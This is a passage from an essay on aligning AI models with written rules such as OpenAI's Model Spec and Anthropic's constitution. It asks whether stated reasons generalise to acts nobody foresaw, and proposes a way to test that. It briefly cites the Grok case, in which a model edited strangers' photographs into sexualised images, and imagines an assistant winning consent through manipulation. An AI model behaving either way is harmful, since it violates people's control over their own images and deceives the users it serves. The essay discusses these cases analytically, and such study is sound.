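One objection is that written rules only replace labelers' dated judgments with those of a company's staff. Großmann argues that written principles, like preference data, move the alignment problem into the specification, which may fail to capture what people want. At OpenAI, dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. They can think about a question for longer than a labeler, but they are far less representative than a survey sample, and they work for a company with a financial interest in the answer.

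Written rules also leave some cases undecided. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) compares the target of training to an incomplete contract. Nobody can write a contract that covers every event, so people rely on courts, customs and shared norms to fill the gaps. A rule against "harmful bias", for instance, leaves open what counts as harmful and as bias, and the answer may depend on the place. OpenAI makes a similar comparison, saying that a written constitution needs case law for situations its drafters didn't foresee.

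A document can give reasons, which a list of preference labels can't, and a model can apply a reason to an act nobody anticipated. Many of the Grok pictures contained no nudity, so a model that had learned only to avoid erotica might still have put a stranger in a bikini. The reason in the 2024 draft, that some content is out of place in a professional setting, wouldn't have helped much either, because it would count equally against retouching a woman's holiday photograph when she wanted it done. A model that had learned that people should control sexual images of themselves could retouch the holiday photograph and refuse to edit the stranger's.

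A written reason can guide a model on new acts only if it is the right reason. Even the right reason can apply too broadly. If consent were all that mattered, a model would have to refuse every satirical picture of a politician, so the writers also need a reason about political speech and a way to weigh the two. New acts sometimes reveal a consideration that nobody had thought of, as when an assistant wins a user's consent by manipulation. No stated reason will cover that until somebody notices the problem and revises the text.

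Anthropic relies on reasons more heavily than OpenAI does. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic explains most of what it asks of Claude and keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions. It writes that parts of the document will probably look mistaken in hindsight and that it intends to revise them. It also asks Claude to approach moral questions with the humility appropriate to open scientific ones, and to stay uncertain between competing views instead of adopting one theory. That should make the model less likely to treat Anthropic's opinions as final. But uncertainty doesn't settle how a model should respond when a user uploads a photograph, and the model still has to help or refuse.

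OpenAI argues that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing specific to debate, and the model would in practice decide what to refuse. Published rules also force a company to make its changes openly, though this advantage shrinks as the model interprets more for itself. OpenAI warns that its ranker's results can change with the underlying model. Two generations of models might likewise treat the same request differently under the same written rule, which users would experience as a rule change that no version of the document recorded.

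A developer could test whether the reasons in an old version of its rules cover newer acts. It could give the October 2025 text to several models, and to people who hadn't followed the Grok affair, and ask whether a model should edit a stranger's photo to show them in a bikini. OpenAI already wants rules clear enough that one reader's answer to a realistic request would seem plainly right or wrong to another reader. If the readers agreed about the bikini edit and cited the same passage, the reasons would cover an act the text had not described. If they disagreed, the developer would know which passage to rewrite and could do so before the next model made such an edit.
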